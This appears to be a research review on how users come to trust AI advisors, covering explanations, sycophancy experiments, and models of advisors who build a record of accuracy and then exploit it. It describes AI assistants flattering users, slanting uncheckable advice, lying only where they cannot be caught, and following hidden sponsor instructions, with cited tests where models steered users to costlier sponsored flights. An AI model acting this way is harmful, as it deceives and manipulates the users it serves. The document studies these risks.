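Explanations may matter less when people can easily look at the evidence. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Four of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use each verdict or do more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. All three groups could click to open the two documents each verdict was based on.

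The form of explanation made no clear difference to how often people used the AI's verdicts, how confident they were in their decisions or how much they trusted the AI. People used the verdict 58% of the time when given an explanation of the verdict, 52% when given an explanation of the uncertainty and 54% when given neither. The study was large enough to detect a medium-sized effect but could have missed a small one. In all three groups, people used right verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones (73% against 36% overall).

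About 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim, while Ding and colleagues' participants checked fewer than one answer in ten. The documents were on the same screen, and participants had to decide whether the AI was good enough to use. Neither is true for people asking an assistant for advice at home, so this null result may not apply to them.

Explanations reduced checking. People opened all the documents 83% of the time without an explanation and 55–57% of the time with one. Mistakes did not measurably increase, but the explanations were honest attempts to describe the documents. An explanation that misdescribes its sources will mislead the people who skip them. People who trusted the AI more also tended to use its explanations more and the evidence less.

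The experiments suggest that explanations help when people can check them against something the assistant didn't write. Fan and colleagues' participants could do this when they knew the subject, and Warren and colleagues' participants could do it by opening a document. Otherwise, an explanation can make an answer more convincing without making it easier to check.

The wording of a reason also affects whether anyone can check it. If an assistant recommends a pension fund because it charges 0.2% a year and the alternative charges 0.8%, the user can look up both figures. If it says the fund suits a cautious investor in today's market, the user has little to look up. But checking the stated reasons won't reveal what the assistant has left out. A user who confirms both charges may trust the recommendation more and still not know that the cheaper fund charges a 5% fee for leaving early.

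## How agreement and flattery earn trust

Someone who can't check an assistant's reasons can still compare its conclusions with their own. People tend to trust advisors who agree with them, which is often sensible. But users often tell an AI assistant what they think before it answers, so it can agree with them whether or not they are right.

### Agreement as a substitute for feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, proposed that when people don't find out which answers were right, they use their own confidence to judge advisors. Someone who is certain of an answer can be equally certain that anyone who disagrees is wrong, while someone who is guessing learns little from a disagreement. People can therefore work out which advisors are accurate by noticing who agrees with them when they are sure.

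One way to apply this rule is to score each piece of advice by how likely the judge thinks it is to be right. If the judge is 90% sure of an answer, an advisor who agrees scores 0.9 and one who disagrees scores 0.1. The judge's estimate of an advisor's accuracy is the average of that advisor's scores.

Suppose a judge faces two-option questions, is 90% sure of half the answers and is guessing on the rest. The judge's confidence is calibrated, so 70% of the answers are right overall. Three advisors would score as follows:

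| Advisor | Actual accuracy | Agreement when judge is sure | Agreement when judge is guessing | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent and good | 90% | 82% | 50% | 63% |
| Independent and weak | 60% | 58% | 50% | 53% |
| Copies the judge | 70% | 100% | 100% | 70% |

The rule underestimates both independent advisors but ranks them in the right order. It ranks the copying advisor first, as a simple count of agreements does. An overconfident judge would rate the copying advisor even higher, because that advisor's score is the judge's average confidence.

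### Three experiments with dots

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the idea with a task in which people saw two boxes of dots for 0.16 seconds and judged which had more. A typical pair had about 210 and 190 dots, and the program adjusted the difference to keep each person right about 70% of the time. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a scale, received an advisor's answer and then marked a final one. About half of them heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers. The researchers measured an advisor's influence by how far people moved their marks.

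In the first experiment, with 46 people, the advisors' answers were independent of the participants', so the rule should have worked. Some advisors were right 80% of the time and others 60%. The more accurate advisors had more influence, even among people who got no feedback.

The second experiment, also with 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. Two of its four advisors agreed with about 79% of a participant's correct answers, but one also agreed with 83% of the participant's mistakes and the other with only 17%. The first advisor therefore agreed more often than the second (80% of the time versus 60%) but was right less often (60% versus 80%).

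Without feedback, people rated the agreeing advisors as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on their ratings. Accuracy did affect how far people moved towards an advisor's answers, but agreement had a larger effect. Feedback made accuracy matter much more in the ratings. Even then, among equally accurate advisors, people gave higher ratings to those who agreed with them more, and moved further towards their answers.

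The third experiment tested whether it matters which answers an advisor agrees with. All three advisors were right 70% of the time and agreed equally often overall. When participants were right, one advisor agreed more often with confident answers, another agreed more often with unsure answers, and the third was equally likely to agree with either. Without feedback, the advisor that favored confident answers had the most influence, although its lead over the one that favored unsure answers could have been due to chance. Participants who received feedback gave the highest ratings to the advisor that favored unsure answers. Confirmation is more useful when people doubt an answer than when they already feel certain of it.

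Advisors who usually agreed with people also had more influence when they disagreed. People had therefore formed a view of each advisor and carried it into later questions, and were not just discounting individual answers they disliked.

Jaquiery and Yeung found a similar pattern when people chose their own advisors. When participants received feedback, they overwhelmingly chose accurate advisors over agreeing ones. Without feedback, they leaned towards advisors who agreed with them, though individuals varied widely.

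### More confidence in the same answer

Agreement can also make people surer of an answer without changing it, which the weight of advice doesn't measure. In *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, Soll, Palley and Rader introduced the influence of advice, which tracks both a person's best guess and the probabilities they give to all the possible answers. When a good advisor largely agreed with someone, that person's confidence rose significantly but their accuracy hardly changed.

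Agreement justifies some extra confidence if the advisor worked independently. Suppose a judge estimates 100 and believes there is a 68% chance that the truth lies within 20 of that. An equally good, independent advisor also says 100. If their errors follow a bell curve, the judge can now be 68% sure that the truth is within about 14. But if the advisor copied the judge, the chance that the truth is within 14 is only 52%. The judge's estimate stays at 100 either way, but a judge who mistakes the copy for independent advice becomes overconfident.

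An assistant can produce the same false confidence by choosing which true examples to show. Batista and Griffiths (2026) point out in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that examples picked to fit a user's guess would mislead even a perfectly rational user. The assistant would have found examples to fit any guess, so they are no evidence of whether this one is right. A user who thinks the examples were chosen at random will still become more confident in the guess.

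In an experiment with 557 people and a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, participants saw the numbers 2-4-6, guessed the rule behind them and said how confident they were. The chatbot gave them more examples over the remaining rounds. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "increases by two" would become more confident after seeing 8-10-12, while 2-8-14 would show that the guess was wrong.

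| Chatbot's instructions | Found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Give examples that fit the user's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Give examples that contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Give random examples of the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot had about the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. People who saw random examples were five times as likely to find the rule. They also became much less confident, which was reasonable because most of them were still wrong. More people in that group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, so exactly how much confidence fell is uncertain. The task was abstract and had low stakes, and people may hold on to beliefs they care about for other reasons.

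### How often AI models affirm their users

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and versions of Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. It focused on whether a model approves of what the user has done or plans to do, which can't be checked like a fact. The researchers used three sets of prompts: 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful, deceptive or illegal acts. Another AI model classified the replies. The researchers then excluded unclear replies and calculated the share of the rest that affirmed the user's action.

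On the general requests, people affirmed the user 39% of the time and the models did so 48% more, which seems to mean 48 percentage points and would put the models at about 87%. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the user in 51% of cases, although the forum had judged all of these users to be in the wrong. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. Many replies took no clear position, so for a typical model the rate for general requests is based on about 885 of 3,027 replies, and the rate for harmful acts on about 1,430 of 6,560.

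The human comparison is open to a stronger objection. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in an earlier version of the paper that the human replies to general requests were top-voted Reddit answers and columns by professional advice writers. People who write for an audience may be harsher than a friend or colleague would be in private. On the forum posts, the human rate had to be 0%, because the researchers selected only posts where the community had ruled against the user. Any new judge, human or machine, would probably side with some of those users.

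Cheng and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they used judgments from paid online workers instead of the forum's verdicts. Maier and colleagues' donation experiment is a better comparison because its human advisors were not writing for an audience. The AI affirmed users in 87% of live chats, and human advisors did so in 47%, so Reddit's harshness probably doesn't explain the whole gap. However, the experiment covered only one model and one kind of decision.

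### Effects on people in a conflict

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments on how affirmation affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict where the forum had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either affirmed or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much the affirming replies changed people's average ratings on seven-point scales, compared with the disapproving ones:

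| Experiment | People | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

In letters to the other person in the conflict, 75% of people who got disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who got affirming ones. A warm tone did not change people's judgments of the conflict. People trusted a reply more when they thought a human had written it, but affirming replies influenced them about as much when they thought an AI had.

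People also preferred the affirming replies. They rated these replies 9–15% higher in quality and, in the first and third experiments, said they were 13% more likely to return to that model. They trusted its ability and integrity 6–9% more. Developers often train models on users' approval, so this preference could make future models more agreeable.

Participants don't seem to have noticed the bias. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* reports that they rated both kinds of AI as equally objective, perhaps because the affirming replies seldom said outright that the user was right. For example, one user had misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics" of the relationship.

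The experiments had no group that received neutral advice or no advice. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, the researchers told the comparison model in the imagined conflicts to be critical but polite. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, rather than affirmation making them surer. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been right to feel more justified.

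### When sycophantic advice still helps

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,510 US adults ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and how to estimate a tax bill. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without a chat, or after talking for a few minutes to either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic.

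The ordinary chatbot was also sycophantic, with 62% of the considerations it raised, on average, supporting the user's leaning. Yet it moved people away from their leanings. Without a chat, the final choices of people leaning in opposite directions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, about a fifth. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had expected the gap to grow.

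The likely explanation is that the other 38% of considerations included things people had overlooked. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. The more sycophantic chatbot, which supported the user's leaning 77% of the time, left the gap between the two sides about as wide as it was without a chat. So sycophancy did affect people, but the ordinary chatbot's useful information outweighed it. The more sycophantic chatbot also made people more certain than the ordinary one did, and seemed to improve their accuracy less.

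The share of supporting considerations a chatbot presented was the best predictor of how it affected people's choices, and flattery was the weakest. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that a warm tone made no difference to people's judgments, but flattery was the tactic most closely linked to success in Jones and colleagues' experiment.

Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. This seems to contradict Cheng and colleagues, but they compared approval with disapproval, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared a fairly agreeable chatbot with a very agreeable one. People may like some agreement without wanting ever more of it. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found that their ordinary chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average. They saw no clear sign that newer models were more sycophantic.

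The subject of the advice probably matters too. An assistant asked about a tax bill can agree with the user and still supply facts they lack, but when asked about a quarrel, it has only the user's side. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, so users may never hear what would have changed their mind.

Over time, users may also hear less disagreement from other people. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 people on how sycophantic assistants affect the way users experience human company. If talking to friends starts to feel like hard work, people may lose the advisors most likely to tell them they are wrong.

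### Entrenching errors and banking trust

Sycophancy can harm people by entrenching their mistakes, as experiments have shown within limits. Batista and Griffiths' participants became more confident in wrong rules after talking to an ordinary chatbot, and Cheng and colleagues' participants felt more justified in imagined conflicts where most outsiders thought they were wrong. But Conlon and Schwardmann found that, across a wide range of decisions, sycophancy does not usually have this effect, at least when the assistant also provides useful information.

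An advisor with a hidden aim could also agree with a user now to earn trust, so that the user will follow its advice later on something else. Suppose an assistant spends months endorsing a user's sensible views on budgeting and debt, then recommends a pension fund that pays its developer a commission. The early replies do no harm and may all be correct. They aren't sycophantic, because they affirm only what the facts support, so someone testing the assistant for sycophancy could miss that it was building trust to exploit later.

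The evidence for this second harm is indirect. Pescetelli and Yeung showed that advisors who usually agree have more influence when they disagree. The third experiment is especially relevant because one advisor backed people's confident answers but agreed less often when they were unsure, which is when an advisor trying to steer them would want to disagree. But these advisors followed fixed probabilities and had no aim of their own, and the questions were about dots. Cheng and colleagues found that affirmation raises trust and the wish to return, but did not test whether people then followed the model's advice on another subject. Maier and colleagues' donation results showed that higher trust ratings alone don't establish that an assistant could steer people this way.

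## How a good track record can be built and then used

Advisors can also earn trust by being right, which is a better reason to trust them than their agreement or flattery. An advisor needs to know a good deal to build a long record of correct answers. But a record covers only past advice, and the advisor may have had nothing to gain by giving bad advice at the time. An advisor with a hidden aim could be accurate for months and then mislead the user once, when it matters most.

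### Learning from results

People can learn from an advisor's record most easily when they get feedback on outcomes. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) measured how much weight people gave to advice in three studies and how much they would pay for it in a fourth. People formed opinions of advisors quickly but revised them unevenly, so an advisor may lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Yaniv and Kleinberger relate this to a general tendency to give bad information about someone more weight than good.

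A judge can reasonably lose more trust in an advisor after a wrong answer than they gain after a right one. Suppose the judge thinks an advisor is equally likely to be an expert, who is right 90% of the time, or a mediocre advisor, who is right 60% of the time. One right answer should raise the chance that the advisor is an expert from 50% to 60% (0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6)). One wrong answer should instead lower it to 20% (0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4)), and it would then take four right answers in a row to bring it back above 50%.

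Judging an advisor quickly is riskier. If an expert and a mediocre advisor of this kind each answer five questions, the mediocre one will do at least as well about 21% of the time.

People can sometimes judge advisors without feedback. Jones and colleagues describe how Yaniv and Kleinberger's participants may have done this when guessing the dates of historical events. Each piece of advice was a best guess with a range around it. A range of several centuries suggested that the advisor had little idea, and a guess of 1450 for the signing of the US Constitution was obviously wrong. A guess close to the truth could also jog a participant's memory. People need to know something about the subject to use these clues, just as they do when they use agreement in place of feedback.

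Losing trust quickly after an error protects people from advisors that are often wrong. It gives much less protection from an advisor that needs to mislead them only once, because they lose trust only after the harm has happened.

### Friends, and enemies who act like friends

Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a judge who has to decide whether to trust an advisor with unknown motives. The advisor may be a friend, who wants the judge to do well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The judge can learn which only from the advisor's behaviour. An enemy therefore has a reason to give accurate and useful advice for a while, then exploit its reputation when the stakes are high enough. The value of a reputation can also keep people honest, which Sobel uses to explain why some long-term arrangements work without binding contracts.

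A simple case has two rounds of advice. Let p be the probability that the advisor is a friend, who always tells the truth, and let q be the probability that an enemy lies in the first round. After the first round, the judge finds out whether the advice was true. If it was, Bayes' rule gives:

probability of a friend after a truthful round = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − q))

If p and q are both 0.5, the probability rises from one half to two thirds (0.5 / 0.75). If the advisor lied, it falls to zero.

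Suppose the second round is about a pension. Following a friend's advice would gain the judge £1,000, while following an enemy's would lose £1,500, since an enemy has no reason to tell the truth in the last round. The judge should follow the advice only if the chance that the advisor is a friend is above 60%. At the original 50%, following it would lose £250 on average. One truthful answer about something minor has raised the chance to two thirds, so following the pension advice would now gain about £167 on average.

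However, the judge has to guess q, which the enemy can choose. If an enemy always tells the truth in the first round, q is 0 and the formula gives p, the probability the judge started with. Friends and enemies both pass the test, so the judge learns nothing from a pass and should refuse the pension advice. But a judge who still assumes that enemies lie half the time will accept it.

Suppose a lie in the first round would also gain the enemy something, though less than one in the second. If both players were perfectly rational, the enemy would then lie in the first round one third of the time, which leaves the judge at exactly 60% and indifferent between following the advice and refusing it. So in theory a careful judge can limit how often enemies profit by waiting, but can't stop them entirely. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study how spies' reputations affect the use of secret intelligence,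 note that in models like these trust-building typically comes before exploitation.

### Lying when it counts

*An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) gives an example from a book by the psychologist Robert Cialdini. A waiter serving large parties would tell the first customer that their choice of starter wasn't good that evening and recommend a cheaper one. After showing that he would give up a sale, he recommended the most expensive wine.

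They tested this tactic with students in Paris. In each game, a sender and a receiver played 20 turns. On each turn, the sender knew whether a hidden number was 0 or 1 and sent a message about it. The receiver then chose a value between 0 and 1, earned more the closer it was to the truth, and learned the right answer. The fifth turn counted five times as much as any other. One sender in five was a computer that always told the truth. The rest were people who earned more when the receiver was further from the truth. Receivers did not know about this incentive, but they knew that human senders lied half the time on average.

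About 28% of the human senders told the truth four times and then lied on the fifth turn, twice the rate that standard theory predicts. These senders averaged 361 points over the first five turns, compared with 292 for those who lied earlier.

Most receivers did not anticipate this tactic. Of those who had received four truthful messages, 57% trusted the sender more on every turn, including the fifth, while 24% became more cautious on the fifth. Ettinger and Jehiel think most people assumed that a human sender was equally likely to lie on any turn. Under that assumption, four truthful messages raise the chance that the sender is the honest computer from 20% to 80% (0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5⁴)). In fact, a receiver was more likely to meet a human using this tactic than the honest computer.

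In another version, the researchers told receivers that the human senders' interests were opposed to theirs. The tactic still earned clearly more than other strategies in the first two games, but the advantage had mostly gone by the third. The information therefore seems to have helped only once people had some practice, which someone choosing a pension fund may not get because they may do it only once or twice in a lifetime.

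### How honest mistakes provide cover

In Sobel's model, an enemy is exposed by its first lie because friends are never wrong. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extended the model to advisors with imperfect information, such as company insiders and investment gurus. Even an honest forecaster is sometimes wrong, so a wrong forecast doesn't prove dishonesty. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without anyone being certain of it.

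Suppose an honest assistant is right on 90% of two-option questions. A dishonest one knows just as much, but on one question in ten it gives the answer it expects to be wrong. It is still right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If a judge starts out thinking the two are equally likely, a wrong answer should lower the chance that the assistant is honest from 50% to 36%, and seven right answers in a row would restore it. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the assistant is right 82% of the time rather than 90%, the judge would need to score about 130 answers. If the dishonest assistant saved its lies for important questions, the average would also not show how much harm they did.

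Advisors can also choose lies that results won't expose. *The Way People Lie in Markets* (Tergiman and Villeval, 2019) found this in an experiment with 579 people. Participants acting as project managers saw three cards, each with a 50% chance of showing a star. They told an investor how many stars they had, and the investor decided whether to invest. The computer then revealed one card at random, and the investment succeeded if that card showed a star.

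A manager with no stars is certain to be caught if he claims three but can't be caught if he claims two, because an honest manager with two stars might also reveal a blank card. When managers met a new investor each time, up to 97% of those who lied told lies that the card could expose. When they kept the same investor, these lies became rare, partly because investors often stopped investing with managers they had caught. But the threat to their reputation had no discernible effect on lies that a single card couldn't expose.

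An AI assistant could do the equivalent by getting facts right and slanting its recommendations. A user can catch a wrong interest rate, but can't easily tell a recommendation of the second-best savings account from an honest judgment about what suits them.

### Five conversations with an AI advisor

Jones and colleagues ran four experiments on whether people learn how reliable an AI advisor is. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions and said how sure they were of each answer. The questions were mostly puzzles about physics, probability and logic, such as which way a helium balloon moves in a car accelerating forwards (it also moves forwards). Participants then discussed five of the questions with an advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered them again.

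The AI advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The researchers gave it an answer to argue for and permission to lie. Participants who chatted with it were told only that they would talk to "an advisor" that might not always be correct.

The first four chats gave the advisor a track record. Helpful advisors argued for the right answer all four times, mixed ones twice and unhelpful ones never. In every case, the advisor agreed with the participant's original answer on two questions and disagreed on the other two. In the fifth chat, it always disagreed. The table shows how many people adopted its answer to that last question:

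| Experiment | Advisor | Feedback | Helpful record | Mixed record | Unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI chat | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | AI chat | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | AI chat | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | AI chat | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line AI hint | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line AI hint | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | AI chat | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Human chat | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

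The percentages can't be compared directly across experiments because the last question differed. In the first two experiments, the participant was unsure of the answer, and the advisor argued for the right one about half the time. In the third, the last question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so the advisor was always wrong. In the fourth, participants were usually sure of their answer but right only about half the time.

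When participants learned the right answer after each chat, they followed the helpful AI much more than the unhelpful one. Without this feedback, the AI's record made no clear difference. The apparent preference for the unhelpful AI in the third experiment (48% against 38%) could be due to chance.

Even with feedback, many people kept following bad advice when they were unsure of their own answer. In the first experiment, 61% adopted the answer of an AI they had just seen get four questions wrong. Jones and colleagues estimate that 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure participants were. Participants also rated this AI's reliability low, at 2.5 out of 7 on average, so they often followed an advisor they had rated unreliable.

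People without feedback did notice some of the bad advice. In the first four chats of the second experiment, when the AI disagreed with them, they adopted the unhelpful AI's answers 53% of the time and the helpful AI's 83%. But in the fifth chat they followed both equally, so rejecting particular answers had not made them warier of the advisor. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

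People also couldn't tell from feedback why an advisor was wrong. In the first experiment, participants rated the likelihood that the unhelpful AI had made honest mistakes at 5.7 out of 7 on average, and the likelihood that someone had told it to mislead them at 5.9. The researchers had in fact told it to argue for wrong answers. This uncertainty gives a deceptive advisor the kind of cover that Benabou and Laroque describe.

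### Hints, human advisors and flattery

Some people in the third experiment got only a one-line message stating which answer was correct, instead of a conversation. They followed the advice less often than people who had a conversation, but when they got feedback, they also distinguished between good and bad records. People may simply have learned whether the advisor's choices tended to be right or wrong. The experiment produced no strong evidence that talking to a helpful AI built any further trust.

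In the fourth experiment, some of the advisors were other participants. People relied on the AI more overall, but that comparison includes questions where the advisor supported the participant's original answer. When the advisor disagreed on the first question, before it had a track record, people adopted the AI's answer 83% of the time and the human's 50%.

A good record clearly helped the AI but not the human advisors. One likely reason is that the human advisors often didn't understand the answers they had to defend. Even when arguing for the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. An advisor who gives a bad reason for the right answer may get little credit for being right. Expert human advisors might have benefited as much as the AI did.

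Jones and colleagues also used an AI model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations. Flattery had the most robust link with success. When the AI flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant would adopt its answer were about 2.5 times as high. For example, if the success rate were 60% without flattery, it would be about 79% with it. But the researchers did not assign flattery at random, so it may not have caused the difference. An advisor may be more likely to flatter someone who already seems open to persuasion, although the analysis accounted for whether the participant's opening message disagreed or asked probing questions.

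People who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder to persuade. Those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability did better on questions about those subjects but were no harder to persuade.

### How far the results apply

The experiments may exaggerate how badly people judge an advisor without feedback. The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong, and 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. They also made sure that each participant got two of the first four questions wrong, and that the advisor disagreed with the participant on two. This made it hard for participants to judge the advisor by whether it agreed with answers they were sure of, as people had done in Pescetelli and Yeung's experiments with dots. People who ask an assistant about their own work are probably right more often than these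 participants when they feel sure, so they may catch more of its errors.

The first three experiments used students at one American university. The fourth used American adults recruited online, but every decision-maker in it received feedback, so the failure to learn without feedback has been shown only in students. Nobody earned anything for correct answers, and all five chats were in one session. Real users may care more about the answer and have hundreds of conversations with the same assistant. They may also get partial feedback, such as a colleague's doubts or a plan that half works, which none of the experiments included.

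The AI was also an imperfect stand-in for a determined deceiver, because GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 conceded or changed their position in 8% of conversations when they had to argue for wrong answers. GPT-5 never did this in the fourth experiment, but the researchers had already removed the questions on which the AI conceded most often.

### Whether an assistant needs to earn trust first

In Sobel's theory, an enemy tells the truth at first because the judge may not otherwise follow its advice when the stakes are high. But Jones and colleagues found that many people follow an AI advisor from the start. In their fourth experiment, participants who disagreed with the AI on the first question adopted its answer 83% of the time. On the last question, after the AI had built a perfect record, the rate was 90%, a rise that could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisors starts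 high and tends to be lost, not gained. This fits Yaniv and Kleinberger's asymmetry, though a rate that starts at 83% also has more room to fall than to rise.

An assistant that users already trust could mislead them without first proving itself. In the pension example, a judge who starts out 90% sure that the advisor is a friend should follow its advice straight away. Telling the truth would then mainly serve to keep that trust, and an advisor would need to be truthful only where users might discover a lie. An assistant with a hidden aim would therefore have reason to be accurate about facts users can look up, but less reason to wait before slanting advice they can't check.

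But the third experiment suggests that a proven record can still add a lot to an AI's influence. Among people who were confidently right, the helpful AI talked 67% into the wrong answer when feedback had confirmed its earlier advice, and only 38% when it hadn't. Jones and colleagues did not test this difference, but they assigned people to the groups at random, and with 39 to 61 people in each group, chance would not easily produce a difference this large.

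An exploratory comparison in the fourth experiment also suggests this. It accounts for the helpful AI always being right on the first question but only about half the time on the last. In this comparison, a good record raised the AI's success from 74% to 90%, though the increase was less certain with a broader baseline.

A good track record may matter little to people who are unsure of their answer, since most of them follow the AI anyway. It seems to matter more when the advisor tries to change a user's firm opinion. A user who has settled on a sensible pension fund might ignore a stranger's suggestion to switch, but switch funds if the suggestion comes from an assistant that has been right all year.

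### From checkable questions to uncheckable ones

People learn about an assistant mostly from questions where results arrive quickly, such as whether code runs, a recipe works or a train leaves when the assistant said it would. They may then ask it whether to change careers, end a relationship or move their savings. The results of these decisions may take years to appear, and they are hard to interpret because so much else affects them. Someone who doesn't get a job can't easily tell whether the assistant's interview advice was bad. On some personal and political questions, no result will ever show whether the advice was right.

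An assistant that explains tax law accurately probably knows something about pensions too, so it makes some sense to carry trust over from questions users can check to questions they can't. But accurate answers are evidence of competence, and may not be evidence of goodwill. Suppose a misused assistant lies only when users can't check its answer. On checkable questions its probability of lying, q, is 0, so the formula leaves the probability that it is a friend at p however many answers it gets right. A user who starts out 50% sure of its goodwill, and assumes that a dishonest assistant would lie half the time, would be 99.9% sure after ten correct answers.

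The experiments have tested only part of this strategy. Ettinger and Jehiel's receivers carried trust from minor decisions to a major one, but they learned the truth after both. Jones and colleagues' questions covered several subjects, so a participant might have judged an advisor on probability puzzles and then followed it on physics. But all of the questions had definite answers, and participants who received feedback could expect to learn every answer, including the last. They may have been more or less careful than they would be with advice that nobody will ever check.

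Some evidence suggests that trust doesn't carry over strongly from one situation to another. *Cognitive Model of Trust Dynamics Predicts Human Behavior* describes an experiment in which people played two different strategic games with computer agents. Their trust depended on how the agent behaved, but there were no deep transfer effects across the conditions. The agents followed simple strategies and didn't give advice, so people may respond quite differently to a fluent assistant that answers questions on every subject.

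Bailey and colleagues found that people move further towards advice when a question is uncertain or subjective, which makes the gap more important. People might rely heavily on an assistant for such questions whatever its record elsewhere, or a good record might make them rely on it even more.

To test whether an assistant's track record influences decisions with no correct answer, researchers could first give people several checkable questions with feedback and vary how often the assistant is right. The assistant would then promote one option in a decision such as how to divide a donation between two charities. Another group would face the same decision without having seen any record, and the researchers could compare how many people in each group chose the promoted option.

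## How an assistant could come to steer its users

An assistant could acquire a hidden aim in three ways. An organisation could direct it to serve the interests of someone other than the user. Training could reward it for winning approval, whether or not its advice is good. Or training could leave it with an aim of its own that it can further by influencing people. Only the first requires someone to want the advice slanted.

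### Sponsors and other operators

The operator is the organisation that sets up an assistant for its users, usually through a system prompt. This is a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's first message and that users don't normally see. One sentence in it can be enough to give the assistant a hidden aim. A shop could add such a sentence to sell more, an employer to discourage complaints, a political campaign to win votes and a government to build support for a policy. The user is exploited if the model follows the instruction and nobody tells the user.

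Advertising gives the companies behind the major assistants a commercial reason to steer users. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT on adult American users of its free plan and its low-cost Go plan (OpenAI, 2026). It then added eight more countries, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is bringing ChatGPT ads to 31 European countries*. By the end of August, ChatGPT had tens of thousands of advertisers and was earning ad revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). People on the more expensive plans don't see ads. Google's AI answers also carry ads, mostly for clothing and electronics (Southern, 2026, *Ads In Google AI Answers Concentrate In Apparel & Electronics*).

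OpenAI says that ChatGPT's answers remain "independent and unbiased", which would mean that advertisers are buying attention and have no influence on the advice. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* also tells marketers that they can reach people who are "actively exploring, comparing, and making decisions", which is when slanted advice would be worth most to advertisers. Users have no easy way to check that the ads don't affect the answers.

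Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested what models do when an operator's instructions favor a sponsor. They had 23 models act as flight-booking assistants, with a system prompt that suggested prioritizing certain airlines. When the user asked for a recommendation, the model had to choose between a cheap flight and a sponsored one that cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time when the user's message suggested a well-off traveler and 49% when it suggested a poor one.

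The user can lose much more from such a recommendation than the company gains. Suppose the flights cost £200 and £380, and the company earns a 10% commission on the second. A user who follows the recommendation pays an extra £180 so that the company can earn £38.

To see what the models were responding to, Wu and colleagues varied the commission and the user's wealth and fitted this equation to each model's choices:

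log-odds of recommending the sponsored flight = α + β × (cheap fare − sponsored fare) / wealth + γ × commission rate × sponsored fare

Here α is the model's general readiness to recommend the sponsored flight, β is how much it responds to what the extra cost means to the user, and γ is how much it responds to the company's earnings. Most models responded to the user's position, but less consistently to the commission. They don't seem to have been maximizing the company's earnings, although some recommended the sponsored flight so often that a higher commission could hardly have raised the rate. A general suggestion in the prompt was enough to lead models to recommend the sponsored flight.

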